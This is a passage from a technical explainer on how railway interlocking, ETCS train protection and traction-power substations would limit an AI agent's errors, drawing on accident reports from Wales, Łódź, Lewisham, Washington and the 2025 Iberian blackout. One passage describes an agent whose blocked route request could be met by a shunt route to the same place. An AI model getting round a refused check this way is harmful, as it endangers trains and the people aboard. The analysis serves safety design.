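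Approach locking prevents this. RSSB's *Approach Locking and Train Operated Route Release* (1996), a former British standard, states that approach locking is meant to keep an approaching train safe after its authority to proceed has been withdrawn. Under the Australian specification, it takes effect once the driver has seen the green signal, or an earlier signal showing that the next one is green. If someone then cancels the route, it generally stays locked for 120 seconds after the signal returns to red. A train that kept running at 100 km/h would cover more than three kilometres in that time, so by the end it has almost certainly either stopped or entered the route. If it has entered, the occupied track keeps the points locked.

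For these two minutes, the interlocking rejects every request for C–B. The agent has made the passenger train brake hard without helping the freight train. It can at least undo the mistake, because the Australian design allows the signaller to clear signal A again while the route is still locked.

Some other railways follow German principles and lock the route fully as soon as the signal clears, whether or not a train is near. Pachl also mentions railways without a timer for cancelled routes, where the operator must make sure that the train has stopped before releasing the route. Transport Canada's *Canadian Rail Operating Rules* forbid anyone, except in an emergency, to put a signal back to stop in front of an approaching train until the locomotive engineer has confirmed that the train can stop. An agent could not comply through the interlocking alone. It would have to speak to the engineer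 and understand the answer, or leave the cancellation to a person.

### A valid route for the wrong train

Both trains have now passed, and the junction is free. The agent tries to send an express from A to B, but it has confused two train numbers, and the train waiting at signal A is a slow freight train. When the agent requests route A–B, the track is clear, the points are free and no conflicting route is set, so the interlocking accepts the request and the freight train departs ahead of the express. The request breaks no rule because it specifies only the two signals, not the train.

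In this case the mistake causes a delay. If the line divided again beyond B, the agent could also send a train to the wrong destination. Pachl treats this as an ordinary event that can result from an operator's mistake or a malfunction of automatic route setting. Cancelling the route is always safe while no train is approaching the signal, so an error noticed early does little harm.

A train may also be unsuited to the line. An electric train would coast to a halt where the wires end, and a locomotive might be too heavy for a bridge. A typical interlocking has no data on a train's power source or weight, since it registers only that something occupies a section of track.

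Trains can also deadlock even if every route is safe. Suppose the line beyond B is a single track used in both directions. If the agent keeps sending trains to the next station until all its tracks are full, and the trains already there are waiting to come the other way, no train can move. *Verification of Interlocking Systems Using Statistical Model Checking* (2016) treats the requirement that no train is stopped forever as a matter of availability, separate from safety. It checks this requirement by running many simulations, which can give a chosen degree of confidence but not certainty.

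If the shared track contained a level crossing, the interlocking would make sure the barriers were down before the train came, but it might not limit how long they stayed down. An agent that requested every route ten minutes early would close the road for ten minutes each time.

The interlocking also accepts some movements that would normally be dangerous, because trains have to couple together or share a platform. A shunt route may therefore lead onto an occupied track, often with little or no flank protection, and the driver has to go slowly enough to stop short of whatever is there. If an agent's request for A–B fails because a train is standing on the shared track, the agent might find that a shunt route to the same place is available. Checks in the agent's own software could catch many of these errors if they had the right data, or the railway could simply deny the agent access to shunt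 routes.

### Proving that the logic is right

All this depends on the interlocking's program containing every condition it should. Solid State Interlocking, which dates from the 1980s, is the most common type of computer-based interlocking on Britain's main lines. Its core software is the same everywhere, but engineers write separate data for each location, which work much like a program. ORR reports that errors in such data have gone unnoticed in testing.

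To show the effect of one missing condition, Eriksson changed the rule for one signal so that it no longer checked whether a certain track was free. A solver, a program that searches for a situation in which a rule fails, then found one in which the signal was green, the points led to that track, and a train was standing on it. Describing such a situation in a real interlocking can involve millions of variables, so Eriksson's method traces the failure back through the definitions, from the unsafe route to the occupied track and then to the input that the program had not checked.

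A safety proof for an interlocking has to cover every situation, including those nobody thought to test. An interlocking can have around 2^2,000 possible states, far too many to check one by one. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool called SafeCap that instead uses induction, showing that a rule holds when the system starts and that no single step can break it.

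At the junction, the rule is that A–B and C–B are never locked at the same time. When the system starts, neither is locked. The interlocking locks A–B only if C–B is unlocked, and C–B only if A–B is unlocked. Cancelling or releasing a route can only remove a lock. So no single step, and therefore no sequence of steps, can leave both routes locked.

The proof assumes nothing about who sends the requests or whether they make sense. It covers every order and timing, including sequences that no controller would try. This helps anyone who wants to connect an AI agent to a railway, because the rule holds without anyone having to predict how the learned model will behave.

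SafeCap tests 55 signalling principles against every possible change of state. A typical interlocking has about 10,000 such changes, which makes roughly half a million small proofs. In three projects, the computation took between 3 and 265 seconds. By 2021 Iliasov and colleagues had examined 26 British interlockings. Six were trials, in which the tool found known errors in minutes, while manual checking would have taken weeks. It also found places that were safe only because of data elsewhere in the program, which an engineer could later change without noticing the connection. At that time SafeCap supplemented the manual checks. Its developers' most recent work on its mathematical basis is *Proof Semantics of Railway Interlocking* (Laibinis, Iliasov and Romanovsky, 2025).

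Model checking is an alternative that searches the states a system can reach. *Verification of railway interlocking systems* (2015) does this with a combined model of the interlocking and the trains, but the approach could handle only one interlocking at a time.

SafeCap proves that the program follows the signalling principles, not that trains cannot collide. Iliasov and colleagues call proving the latter almost hopeless, because drivers sometimes misjudge their braking and movements such as coupling depend on people. The principles themselves are based on expert review and long experience. The proof also assumes that the trackside equipment matches the plan and that each wire leads to the device named in the data. If someone had swapped the wires that report "normal" and "reverse" at the junction, the proof would still be correct, but signal A could turn green with the points set for line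 C. Faults in wiring and train detection have caused accidents.

The proving software can contain errors too. Seisenberger, ter Beek and colleagues point out in *Safe and Secure Future AI-Driven Railway Technologies* (2022) that a model checker usually supplies an example when it finds a violation, but no evidence when it reports none. They propose that such tools also produce a certificate that could be checked by a much simpler program, itself proved correct.

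A proof applies only to the version of the program the engineers examined. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) argues that cybersecurity becomes part of the safety case once an interlocking is connected for diagnostics, updates or remote management. An agent should therefore be able to request routes but not to access the connection engineers use to update the program.

### Points without an adequate lock: Łódź, 2008

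In January 2008, a 14-year-old boy in the Polish city of Łódź used a converted television remote control to move tram points without permission. No AI agent was involved. *Polish teen derails tram after hacking train network* (Leyden, 2008) says he had entered tram depots to gather information for building the device, and reports four derailed vehicles and twelve people injured in one of the incidents.

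iTnews' *Teenager hacks Polish tram system* describes how a driver who wanted to turn right found the tram veering left. Its rear wagon derailed and hit a passing tram. The boy's own account was more limited than the headlines. In a police statement reproduced in Dark Reading's *Teenage Hacker Takes Over Polish Tram System* (2008), he admitted to switching points three times and causing one derailment.

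The hacker could move the points because tram crews in Łódź set their own route from the cab by infrared signal. This explanation comes from marknewton (2008), a railway forum contributor who heard it from a friend, but it fits the device the hacker used. *Hacking Polish Trams* (Schneier, 2008) included the judgement that a secret code and physical security around the equipment had not been enough.

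Stronger authentication would probably have stopped the boy, but it would not prevent an agent's mistakes, because the agent would have valid credentials. The more relevant protection is a lock that keeps points from moving while a vehicle occupies the track over them, whoever sends the command, as the Australian specification requires. If only the rear wagon derails, the points may well have moved while the tram was on them, although this is not clear from the press reports. With such a lock, the boy could still have switched the points before a tram arrived, but the whole tram would then have stayed on the rails and gone the wrong way. In a depot or yard without this lock, an agent that controlled the points could derail a vehicle with a command it was authorised to send.

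## What stops a train that is told to go too fast?

An interlocking gives a train a safe route but usually does not check the train's speed. If an AI agent tells a train to run at 200 km/h where the limit is 160 km/h, automatic train protection (ATP) has to keep the train to the limit. On a line with the European Train Control System (ETCS), ATP does this very reliably, as long as it has the correct limit.

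### ATO drives, ATP limits

Automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train to its timetable, and automatic train protection (ATP) brakes it if it exceeds its limits. Under the European Union Agency for Railways' operational requirements for ATO (ERA, 2024), ATO can drive a train only in areas where the European Train Control System (ETCS), which provides ATP, guarantees safe movement. ETCS can work without ATO.

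ATP also has to meet a much stricter safety standard than ATO, normally SIL 4. *Yard to station automatic movement system analysis* (Thibault, Mostacchi and colleagues, 2025), a design study led by the French railway SNCF, requires only "basic integrity", a grade below SIL 1, for an ATO system supervised by a driver. This leaves room for learned software in ATO. Xie and Yang describe ATO systems that plan how a train accelerates and brakes using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error. A bad plan wastes energy or makes the train late, but ATP's limits still apply. An agent in a control centre would also rely on ATP to enforce those limits, though it would be one step further from the train's controls.

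### How ETCS decides when to brake

The onboard computer starts from the movement authority and the speed profile of the line. The profile includes permanent limits and temporary speed restrictions for problems such as damaged track. The train also has its own maximum speed, and the lowest of these limits applies at each point along the line.

The computer then needs to predict how well the train will brake. According to ERA's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020), it does not use the nominal performance of the emergency brake but a lower figure that the train should almost always achieve:

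a_safe = a_nominal × K_dry × [K_wet + w × (1 − K_wet)] + a_gradient

K_dry allows for variation between emergency stops on dry rails, and K_wet for the loss of grip on wet rails. The infrastructure manager, the company responsible for the track, chooses w, from 0, which applies the full wet-rail reduction, to 1, which applies none of it. The last term is negative on a downhill slope. For a train with a nominal deceleration of 1.0 m/s², factors of 0.8 and 0.9, and w = 0, the result on level track is 0.72 m/s². K_dry can be very cautious. In ERA's example of a high-speed train, only one emergency stop in a billion on dry rails should fall short of the deceleration it gives.

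A train with a fixed set of coaches has the same brakes every day, so the computer can store their data permanently. For a freight train, the driver or the person who prepares the train enters a braked weight percentage. Braked weight is a rating of a vehicle's braking power, and the percentage is the combined braked weight of all the vehicles divided by the total weight of the train. The computer converts this percentage into a deceleration.

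With these data, the computer calculates a braking curve backwards from each place where the train must stop or slow down. Several times a second, it works out the last point at which the emergency brake would still be enough, allowing for errors in the measured speed and for the time the brakes take to build up force. It also sets earlier limits so the driver can brake first.

| Limit the train reaches | What ETCS does |
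|---|---|
| Indication | Shows the driver that it is time to brake, before the permitted speed starts to fall |
| Permitted speed | Shows that the train is too fast |
| Warning | Sounds an alarm |
| Service brake intervention (optional) | Applies the ordinary brake |
| Emergency brake intervention | Applies the emergency brake, whatever the driver does |

### Braking distances

A simplified formula gives the distance a train needs to stop:

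d = vt + v²/2a

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and a is the deceleration. With a delay of 3 seconds and a deceleration of 0.7 m/s², a train travelling at 160 km/h (44.4 m/s) covers 133 m before the brakes act and 1,411 m while braking, about 1,540 m in total. From 200 km/h it needs about 2,370 m. Increasing the speed by a quarter increases the stopping distance by more than half, because the braking part depends on the square of the speed.

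In ERA's example for 160 km/h, a train of three coaches on a gentle downhill slope needs 2,107 m from the first indication to a standstill. It covers 578 m of this in the 13 seconds allowed for the driver to react, nine before the permitted speed curve and four after it. The remaining 1,529 m is close to the result of the simplified formula. If the railway describes the same train by its braked weight percentage instead of its stored braking data, the total rises to 2,464 m, because this method is less precise and ETCS therefore starts earlier. In another ERA example, a 600-metre freight train needs 2,189 m from only 100 km/h.

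### An agent asks for 200 where the limit is 160

The agent changes the plan that ATO follows so that the train would have to run at 200 km/h to arrive on time. In the driverless design by Thibault and colleagues, ATO combines three sets of speed limits: one for the timetable, one for stopping accurately at the platform and one from the ETCS braking curves. The agent's command affects only the timetable, so in such a design the train would stay at 160 km/h and run late.

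Suppose a fault in the ATO software makes the train accelerate anyway. The alarm sounds just above 160 km/h, and ETCS then applies the service brake or the emergency brake before the train gets near 200 km/h. The same thing happens again if the agent repeats its command and the fault persists. ERA notes that frequent emergency braking can damage the train and the track, so someone should find out why it keeps happening, even though ETCS worked each time.

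Near a stopping point, the agent's command can be too fast even if it is within the line's speed limit. By the simplified formula, a train 1,000 m from the end of its movement authority must go no faster than about 127 km/h. ETCS would brake a train still doing 160 km/h there.

### ATP enforces the data it holds

A train can lose its ATP, as at Urda in Spain, or its ATP can receive wrong information because train detection has failed, as at Fort Totten in Washington. ATP can also work as designed but enforce the wrong limit. The European specification allows ETCS to let a train exceed its safe speed or distance at most twice in a billion hours of running. However, it defines the safe values "as advised to ETCS", according to *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch. If somebody has entered a wrong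 value, the train can therefore run at a dangerous speed without this counting as an ETCS failure.

An agent that helps prepare trains could cause this. Suppose it calculates the braked weight percentage from an outdated list of wagons, so that ETCS uses a deceleration of 0.7 m/s² when the train can achieve only 0.5 m/s². At 160 km/h, ETCS applies the brakes about 1,540 m before the stopping point, which is correct for the data it was given. The train passes that point at about 85 km/h and stops more than 500 m beyond it. The correction factors would compensate for a small error, but not one this large.

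An agent with access to temporary speed restrictions could make a simpler mistake. If it removes a 30 km/h restriction while the reason for it still exists, ATP will permit the normal line speed. Unlike the request for 200 km/h, which exceeded a limit the agent could not change, this mistake raises the limit itself, and every train on the line will run to the new one.

To guard against this danger, the specification requires railways to collect and interpret track data to a quality that matches SIL 4. An agent built on a learned model could not meet this standard alone, so something else would have to check each of its entries independently. An incident in Wales, which involved no AI agent, showed how hard it is to make such a check independent.

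### The Cambrian line, 2017

The Cambrian lines run from Shrewsbury in England to Aberystwyth and Pwllheli on the Welsh coast. In 2011 they became Britain's pilot installation of ETCS. The lines have no signals beside the track, and drivers read their permitted speed from a screen in the cab. In October 2017, seven temporary speed restrictions were in force on the coast line, all near level crossings where people needed more time to see an approaching train.

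The controllers in Machynlleth entered these restrictions on a terminal of a system called GEST. GEST passed them to the radio block centre, the computer that sends movement authorities to trains. The radio block centre kept its permanent speed limits in memory that survives a restart, but it lost the temporary ones at every restart, so GEST had to send them again.

Just after 11 p.m. on 19 October, equipment on a train requested part of a movement authority that it had already given up. The radio block centre restarted itself, as its programmers intended in such a conflict. This happened 10 to 12 times a year. GEST should then have reloaded the restrictions but did not.

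Before letting trains move again, the controllers had to compare the restrictions on the GEST screen with a printed list. The screen showed each restriction with green flags, which meant that the radio block centre was applying it. The button for resuming service was also active, although GEST should have disabled it if the data did not match. Normal running resumed at about 11:19 p.m., and the last three trains of the day completed their journeys.

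The next morning, three trains ran over the coast line without the restrictions, and none of their drivers reported anything. At about 10:02 a.m., the fourth train passed through a 30 km/h restriction between Barmouth and Llanaber at about 80 km/h. A person at a crossing who can see 200 m along the track has 24 seconds of warning if a train is travelling at 30 km/h, but only nine seconds at 80 km/h. Nobody was hurt. The driver reported a fault with his screen, and a technician found that the system was sending no temporary restrictions to any train.

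Restarting the computers did not help. While the technician worked, controllers and drivers fell back on spoken and written instructions. On the advice of an engineer from the supplier, Ansaldo STS, the technician deleted the database and re-entered all the restrictions. A test train ran slowly over the line while its driver confirmed that the restrictions appeared in the cab. Normal service resumed at 3:50 p.m.

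### Why the check on the screen failed

One part of the GEST software sent the restrictions to the radio block centre and also checked that the centre held what the controllers had entered. RAIB concluded that this part had stopped, probably because of a corrupted database entry. RAIB could not confirm the cause because staff had deleted the database and overwritten the event logs while restoring the service.

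The GEST terminal received new data only when something changed, so with the comparison no longer running, it kept displaying the green flags from before the restart. GEST checked its connections to the terminal and the radio block centre every half second. Both connections were working, but nothing monitored the part between them. Tests showed that an error message would have appeared briefly on a screen in an equipment room where nobody normally worked, and neither the training nor the manual explained it.

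GEST met only safety integrity level (SIL) 2, while the function needed SIL 4. Ansaldo STS had intended the controllers' check to make up for this shortfall. The check could work only if the screen received its information independently of the upload, but the written requirements did not include this condition. RAIB thinks the software developers in Spain probably never knew about it.

The approval process also missed the problem. Much of the safety case came from a French high-speed line that was still under development. The French project later moved its temporary restrictions into memory that survives a restart, which happened to remove the danger there, but the Cambrian system kept the old arrangement. Lloyd's Register Rail, the independent assessor, asked for proof that somebody had fully assessed the French version of GEST. It closed the question after receiving an SNCF review that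 predated the change. Network Rail, which owns the line, did not notice the gap in the requirements either, and RAIB considers that it probably lacked the experience to do so at the time.

An agent in the controllers' place would probably have resumed the service too. It might have noticed that all the green flags came back at once, when they normally reappeared one by one, but no rule required anyone to watch for this. Reading the terminal's data directly would have given it the same false confirmation as the screen. The agent would have needed information from beyond the terminal, such as a log of what the radio block centre was sending to trains. Network Rail later added such a check. Staff verify the restrictions against a data logger after every restart, and maintenance workers confirm daily that trains are receiving them.

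### What RAIB recommended

RAIB made five recommendations. It asked Network Rail to define its duties when it buys safety-critical software, to share lessons from software failures across the industry, and to preserve the data that investigators need. It asked the supplier, by then part of Hitachi, to review its safety processes, including its use of separate data paths and error alerts, and to develop a technical solution that met SIL 4 and no longer relied on the controllers' check.

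A follow-up letter from ORR with the same title as RAIB's report, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024), confirms that this solution has been in use since May 2022. The radio block centre now keeps temporary restrictions in memory that survives a restart. Network Rail tested the new system, but the argument that it is safe relies mainly on the standards the developers followed, because conventional testing cannot guarantee that software will always work.

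The new memory protects restrictions from being lost, but it would also reliably store an agent's mistaken deletion. HS1, the high-speed line between London and the Channel Tunnel, has an older arrangement that protects better against this. Its controllers can set restrictions remotely, but staff can also set them with switches in equipment rooms about every 14 km along the line and padlock the switches in position. An agent in a control centre could not remove a restriction padlocked this way, although sending someone to turn a switch takes much longer than typing a number.

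### Lines without continuous ATP

On lines with conventional signals, drivers start braking at a fixed warning signal, which engineers place to suit a certain speed and type of train. If they have allowed 1,540 m for trains to stop from 160 km/h, a train at 200 km/h would pass the red signal at about 120 km/h even if its driver braked immediately at the warning. ETCS would start braking the faster train earlier.

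Under ERA's requirements, ATO could not drive on such a line, so an agent would have to send its speed command to the driver. The main protection against a wrong speed would then be the driver's knowledge of the line. For temporary restrictions, British drivers read weekly notices and look for signs beside the track, and magnets between the rails trigger a warning sound in the cab. The emergency brake comes on if the driver does not acknowledge the sound within a few seconds, but once the driver has acknowledged it, none of these measures enforces the lower speed. The Train Protection and Warning System can brake a train, but only at selected places. ERA considers that systems that react only when a train passes a red signal act too late.

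A correct speed restriction doesn't protect a train if the driver never receives it. On 27 January 2025, trains in south Wales went too fast through blanket speed restrictions, which apply to a whole area instead of a particular spot. *Overspeeds in blanket speed restrictions, south Wales, 27 January 2025* (2025) calls for more robust ways of getting such messages to drivers and signallers, including automatically triggered radio broadcasts. An agent could help by checking that every driver has acknowledged a message, but if it were the only sender, drivers would not receive the messages when it failed.

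Researchers are also trying to run trains without drivers on lines with conventional signals. Thibault and colleagues describe a train that recognises signals with a camera and a learned model. The model observes each signal for up to seven seconds, and a program checks the result against a database of what that signal can display. The train then converts the result into a movement authority and calculates braking curves from it. This puts a learned model on the protective side of the system, where its errors can change the limit. The database check would catch a result that the signal cannot display, but if the signal can show both a green light and a warning light, the check would not catch one mistaken for the other. The study limits these trains to 60 km/h and to short trips between depot and station, and adds a separate protection module with a high SIL that can apply the emergency brake.

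### Dangerous commands within the limit

ATP can brake at the right moment and still fail to stop a train in time if the rails are more slippery than its calculations allow for. Its wet-rail factor comes from tests with a reference level of grip, and ERA describes braking on wet rails as extremely difficult to model. Leaves or pollution can reduce the grip further. If a train can decelerate at only 0.4 m/s² instead of 0.7, the simplified stopping distance from 160 km/h rises from 1,540 to 2,600 m. According to a handbook by ERA (2024), the inputs to its braking-curve calculator include an area of reduced adhesion, so the curves can account for slippery track, but only after somebody reports it. An agent that read drivers' reports of wheels sliding but kept sending trains at full speed would not break any limit held by ATP.

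ATP also doesn't make braking gentle. If an agent changed the train's target speed every few seconds, ATO might brake and accelerate repeatedly, and standing passengers could fall. ATO can have its own comfort limits, but those don't have to meet SIL 4. Long freight trains are particularly sensitive to sudden changes because their couplings have some slack and the air pressure that works the brakes takes time to travel along the train. The front wagons can therefore slow down while those at the rear are still pushing, and the resulting forces can damage couplings or derail a light wagon.

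A commanded speed can also be too low. An electric train needs enough speed to coast through a neutral zone, where it can draw no power. If an agent slows the train to 20 km/h just before the zone to make room for another train, the slowed train may stop inside and be unable to start again. ATP will not intervene, because it enforces maximum speeds, not minimum ones.

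## Why is it harder to make a substation shutdown safe?

Interlocking and ATP respond to danger by stopping trains. An AI agent that opens a substation's breakers also stops trains, but they may stop in a tunnel without air conditioning, and passengers may climb out onto the track. If the agent leaves the power on, or restores it too early, it can electrocute someone. The substation's electrical protection doesn't prevent either outcome, because it has no data on trains or people.

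### How a substation feeds the line

A substation takes high-voltage electricity from the grid and lowers the voltage with a transformer. On direct-current lines, a rectifier then converts the alternating current to direct current. Cables carry the electricity to a section of overhead wire or conductor rail. On PATH, the metro between New Jersey and Manhattan, the conductor rail supplies trains at 650 volts, according to *Port Authority Trans-Hudson Corporation Third Rail Feeder Cable Fire* (2026), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator.

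Unlike a circuit breaker, a disconnector cannot interrupt a large current, but it isolates equipment reliably once the breaker has stopped the current. An earthing switch connects dead equipment to the ground so that the equipment cannot become live while someone works on it. To take a transformer out of service, an operator opens the breaker and then the disconnector, and finally closes the earthing switch.

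Many railways feed a section from substations at both ends, so that trains can keep running if one fails. A fault on the section then draws current from both sides. With linked tripping, the relay that detects the fault opens the breaker at its own end and signals the breaker at the other end to open.

### What electrical interlocks check

National Grid's *Substation Interlocking Schemes* (2018), a British specification for the electricity grid, requires interlocks that stop a disconnector from switching a load current, which would create a dangerous arc. The interlocks must also stop an earthing switch from closing onto a live circuit and a disconnector from energising an earthed circuit. If an agent sends switching commands in the wrong order, the interlocks reject them, much as railway interlocking rejects a conflicting route.

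The interlocking in ABB's *REO 517 Applications Manual*, written for railway equipment, depends only on the state of other switching devices. Whether a breaker can close depends on the disconnectors near it and, in some layouts, an earthing switch. ABB restricts opening in only one special case, at the breaker that joins two of the substation's main conductors. This makes electrical sense because a breaker must be able to open to clear a fault. However, it also means that almost nothing in the substation would block an agent's command to open a breaker, which could strand a train.

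### Danger with the power off and with it on

When a train loses power, its batteries keep the lights and loudspeakers working for a while, but the air conditioning usually stops. Moving trains push air through a tunnel, so ventilation gets worse when they stop. Tunnel fans often have their own power supply, but an agent that shut down a whole substation might switch them off too.

Keeping the power on is dangerous when people get off a train onto the track. In November 2017, a brake fault stopped a London train with about 450 passengers just short of a station. The driver began to evacuate them onto the track while the conductor rail was still live (RAIB, *Detrainment onto live track near Peckham Rye*, 2018).

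Restoring power can also restart a fire. On 8 May 2025, a PATH controller cut the power so that staff could put out a burning cable in a tunnel near Grove Street station. The power came back at about 7:40 a.m. and five trains passed, but by 7:56 the cable was burning again. Smoke filled the platform, police evacuated the station, and five employees needed treatment. The NTSB found that the corroded cable had overheated under normal loads, so the relays probably had no fault current to detect.

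### An overheating transformer

Suppose substation B alone feeds a section of metro tunnel. A normally open breaker can connect this section to the next one, which substation C feeds. Six trains are in B's section, four at platforms and two between stations. B's transformer is overheating because its cooling has failed, and a temperature relay will trip the breakers feeding the section in about eight minutes. The AI agent controlling traction power plans to open them sooner to save the transformer.

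| Order of steps | Check it needs | System that holds the information |
|---|---|---|
| Open the breakers at once | No train is between stations | Signalling |
| Bring the trains to platforms, then open the breakers | Each train in the tunnel has a free platform ahead | Signalling and traffic management |
| | The transformer will last long enough | SCADA |
| Connect the section to C, then open B's breakers | C can carry the extra trains, and the section has no fault | SCADA, with planned departures from traffic management |
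| Restore power after work on the track | Everyone is clear of every rail that will become live | Track-access records, the leader of each crew and an accurate diagram of the power network |

If the agent opens the breakers at once, it protects the transformer, but the two trains may stop in the tunnel. SCADA would show that something was drawing current, but not where the trains were. Letting the transformer overheat for a few minutes is better than having to evacuate hundreds of people through a tunnel. If a passenger had fallen onto the conductor rail, however, the agent would be right to open the breakers at once, even with both trains in the tunnel.

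The agent could instead ask for all trains to wait at stations until the power is off, but if one of the two trains in the tunnel is heading for an occupied platform, it will get stuck behind the waiting train. The train at the platform has to leave for C's section first. The trains also keep drawing power from the hot transformer while they move, so the agent has to compare the time they need with how fast the temperature is rising.

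Feeding the section from C avoids cutting the power at all, provided that C can carry the load. Assume that C has 5 megawatts (MW) to spare, that a standing train uses 0.2 MW for lights and air conditioning, and that an accelerating train uses 3 MW:

one train accelerating: 3 + 5 × 0.2 = 4.0 MW

two trains accelerating: 2 × 3 + 4 × 0.2 = 6.8 MW

The trains can therefore leave only one at a time. If two leave together, C's relays may trip its breakers and cut power to trains in both sections. The agent's software could simulate the load before switching, but the simulation would be useful only if the trains then left as planned.

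With these numbers, the best order is to connect C, let the trains move into stations one by one, and then open B's breakers. If C had no spare capacity, the agent would have to bring the trains to platforms before cutting the power.

An agent should not count on being able to restore power after a shutdown. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's report *Customer Evacuation near Fort Totten and Georgia Ave. Petworth stations* (2021) describes breakers that repeatedly opened and closed on the evening of 13 December 2020. The conductor rail lost power at least five times. At 9:03 p.m. the breakers tripped and the control centre could not close them remotely. Two passenger trains were in the area, and the passengers had to be led out.

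### Restoring power with a crew on the track

Now suppose C has no spare capacity, the agent cuts the power, and a crew goes onto the track to replace a damaged cable. An hour later, the transformer is ready again. If the crew has closed an earthing switch, the substation's interlocks may block the power. If the crew has laid a portable bar between the conductor rail and the running rail, closing the breaker will cause a short circuit, and the relays should trip it again. If the crew relies only on an open breaker, the crew's safety depends on nobody closing that breaker.

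Washington's metro relied on a procedure in such cases, and WMSC's *Metrorail's Improper Power Restoration* (2022) explains how it failed. At 4:03 a.m. on 26 April 2022, a controller mistakenly returned the power tag for a crew near College Park station. The tag recorded that the section had to stay without power. At 4:20 a.m. the power desk restored power while the crew was still on the track. The crew's leader should first have confirmed to two people that everyone was clear of the track. Neither confirmation was complete, and the employee who closed the breaker knew this.

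The metro's software contained a checklist of the required steps, but the checklist did not control the breaker. It could only stop staff from closing the file on a power outage, which they did after restoring the power. Closing a breaker also took two commands from two people, one to enable it and one to close it. The second person sometimes took the first command as proof that the track was clear.

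The employee was more than ten hours into a sixth consecutive 12-hour shift, and the desk was restoring power to at least 12 places within 17 minutes. An agent would not have been tired, but it would have received the same false tag. To do better, it would have had to wait for the crew leader's own confirmation.

Correct information about the crew is not always enough to keep them safe. WMSC's *Improper Roadway Worker Protection* (2021) describes a case in which seven people were working on a track that connects two metro lines. On 5 June 2021, a controller warned a colleague by telephone not to restore power there. The colleague agreed, but at about 6:25 a.m. closed a breaker on one of the lines without realising that it also fed the connecting track, which the diagram on the screen did not highlight as part of the section. A trackside alarm warned the crew, but after they reported it, the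 control centre took about seven minutes to switch the power off again. An agent using the same faulty diagram could easily have made the same mistake. No AI agent was involved in any of these cases.

### Lewisham, 2 March 2018

After ice on the conductor rail stranded the trains at Lewisham in south-east London, both leaving the power on and turning it off were dangerous. The times come from RAIB's *Self-detrainment of passengers onto lines that were still open to traffic* (2019).

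A train at platform 4 tried to leave at about 5:30 p.m. but could barely draw any current. Its driver reported the problem at 5:32 p.m., and two minutes later the signaller routed another train, 2M50, behind it. 2M50 stopped at a red signal outside the station at 5:37 p.m. and blocked a junction. The next train blocked a second junction, and within 18 minutes ten trains were standing still, only one of them at a platform.

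Train 2M50 had no toilets, and many of its passengers were standing. An emergency rule allowed the signallers to let it pass the red signal and enter the platform once the train in front had moved far enough. They took more than an hour to decide to use the rule, partly because the train in front kept moving a little and they expected it to clear the line. Network Rail's guidance suggests treating a train as stranded if it is not expected to move within 10 to 15 minutes, but nobody declared 2M50 stranded. A simple timer would have raised the alarm by 5:52 p.m. without an AI agent.

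At 6:34 p.m., a manager on the track began to arrange a power cut so that he could remove the ice. The operator in the electrical control room could not see exactly where the trains were and had to ask the signallers before deciding which section to switch off. At 6:41 p.m., before this was settled, 2M50's driver reported that a passenger had opened a door and climbed out. The conductor rail was live, and another train had passed that door two minutes earlier.

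The operator switched off the power around 2M50 at 6:44:31 p.m. By then, passengers were also leaving the train behind 2M50. Three of them crossed two neighbouring lines that were probably still live, because the power there stayed on until 6:49:29 p.m. In all, more than 30 people left 2M50 on their own initiative. The shutdown also stranded an eleventh train, which was at a platform.

Nobody could safely restore the power while people were on the track. The first police officers, who arrived at 6:52 p.m., could not find out whether it was off. The trains' batteries ran down, and the lights and loudspeakers began to fail. At about 9:20 p.m., the police, the fire brigade and the railway agreed to restore the power, but a more senior fire officer objected. He wanted assurance that all passengers were accounted for and suggested a search with a thermal camera. Others feared that more passengers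 would climb out if they had to wait longer. The power came back at 9:36 p.m., and the last train started moving at 10:23 p.m. RAIB reports only minor injuries.

An agent would have faced the same choice with the same gaps in its information. It could have learned from the signalling where the trains were, but not where people had walked in the dark. RAIB recommended recognising stranded trains earlier, sharing information better within and between control centres, taking measures against ice, and giving passengers and crews more help. In letters of December 2020, February 2021 and March 2022, ORR recorded all five recommendations as implemented.

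### The Iberian blackout, 28 April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal cut the power to trains wherever they were. Spain's nuclear regulator, CSN (2026), says the grid collapsed at 12:33:24. Emergency workers rescued about 35,000 train and underground passengers in Spain, according to Euronews' *Thousands stranded as power outage hits Iberian Peninsula* (2025).

During the blackout of 28 April 2025, Madrid's metro had 150,000 passengers in 230 trains, according to the regional government's *Díaz Ayuso agradece a los empleados de Metro su trabajo* (Comunidad de Madrid, 2025). Gacetín Madrid reports that 186 trains stopped in stations and 44 in tunnels, and that staff got everyone out and nobody needed medical care. In Catalonia, the regional railway FGC had 46 trains running on its metropolitan lines, nine of them between stations. It ordered an evacuation at 12:42 p.m. and had cleared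 43 trains and all stations by 1:42 p.m., according to Gámez Bartolomé's *Black Out 28 of April 2025 in Iberian Península*.

Trains on the national network were harder to reach. Adif, which runs the network's infrastructure, counted 1,879 affected trains in its presentation *Impact of the blackout on the Spanish railway system*. At 1:30 a.m. the next day, 135 were still stopped in unusual locations. On conventional lines, most passengers had left by themselves, except from trains stopped on open track. On high-speed lines, most had to wait for rescue or a tow. Adif sent 13 locomotives for 20 rescues, the last of which ended at 4:40 p.m. on 29 April.

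The figures support bringing trains to platforms before a planned shutdown. A blackout leaves no time for this, but an agent responding to an overheating transformer may have a few minutes.

The blackout also cut off information, because FGC lost its signalling and communications together with its traction power. Silva and Cruz report in *Resilience of Telecom System in case of power outage* that generators at two data centres in Portugal ran out of fuel about two and a half and three and a half hours into the blackout, and that the systems that support traffic control failed or worked poorly. Few trains were affected because a strike had left only about 2% of the network in use. An agent running in one of these data centres would have stopped working when controllers needed to locate trains. Losing signalling power can force a railway into degraded operation even when trains still have power,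 as it did before the 2011 metro collision in Shanghai.

Normal service did not resume as soon as the electricity returned. FGC's voltage began to recover at 2:52 p.m. but was too low at first. Faults in the interlocking later affected 28 track-circuit modules, and one of the company's lines did not return to normal until 4:55 a.m.

### Links between power, ventilation and signalling

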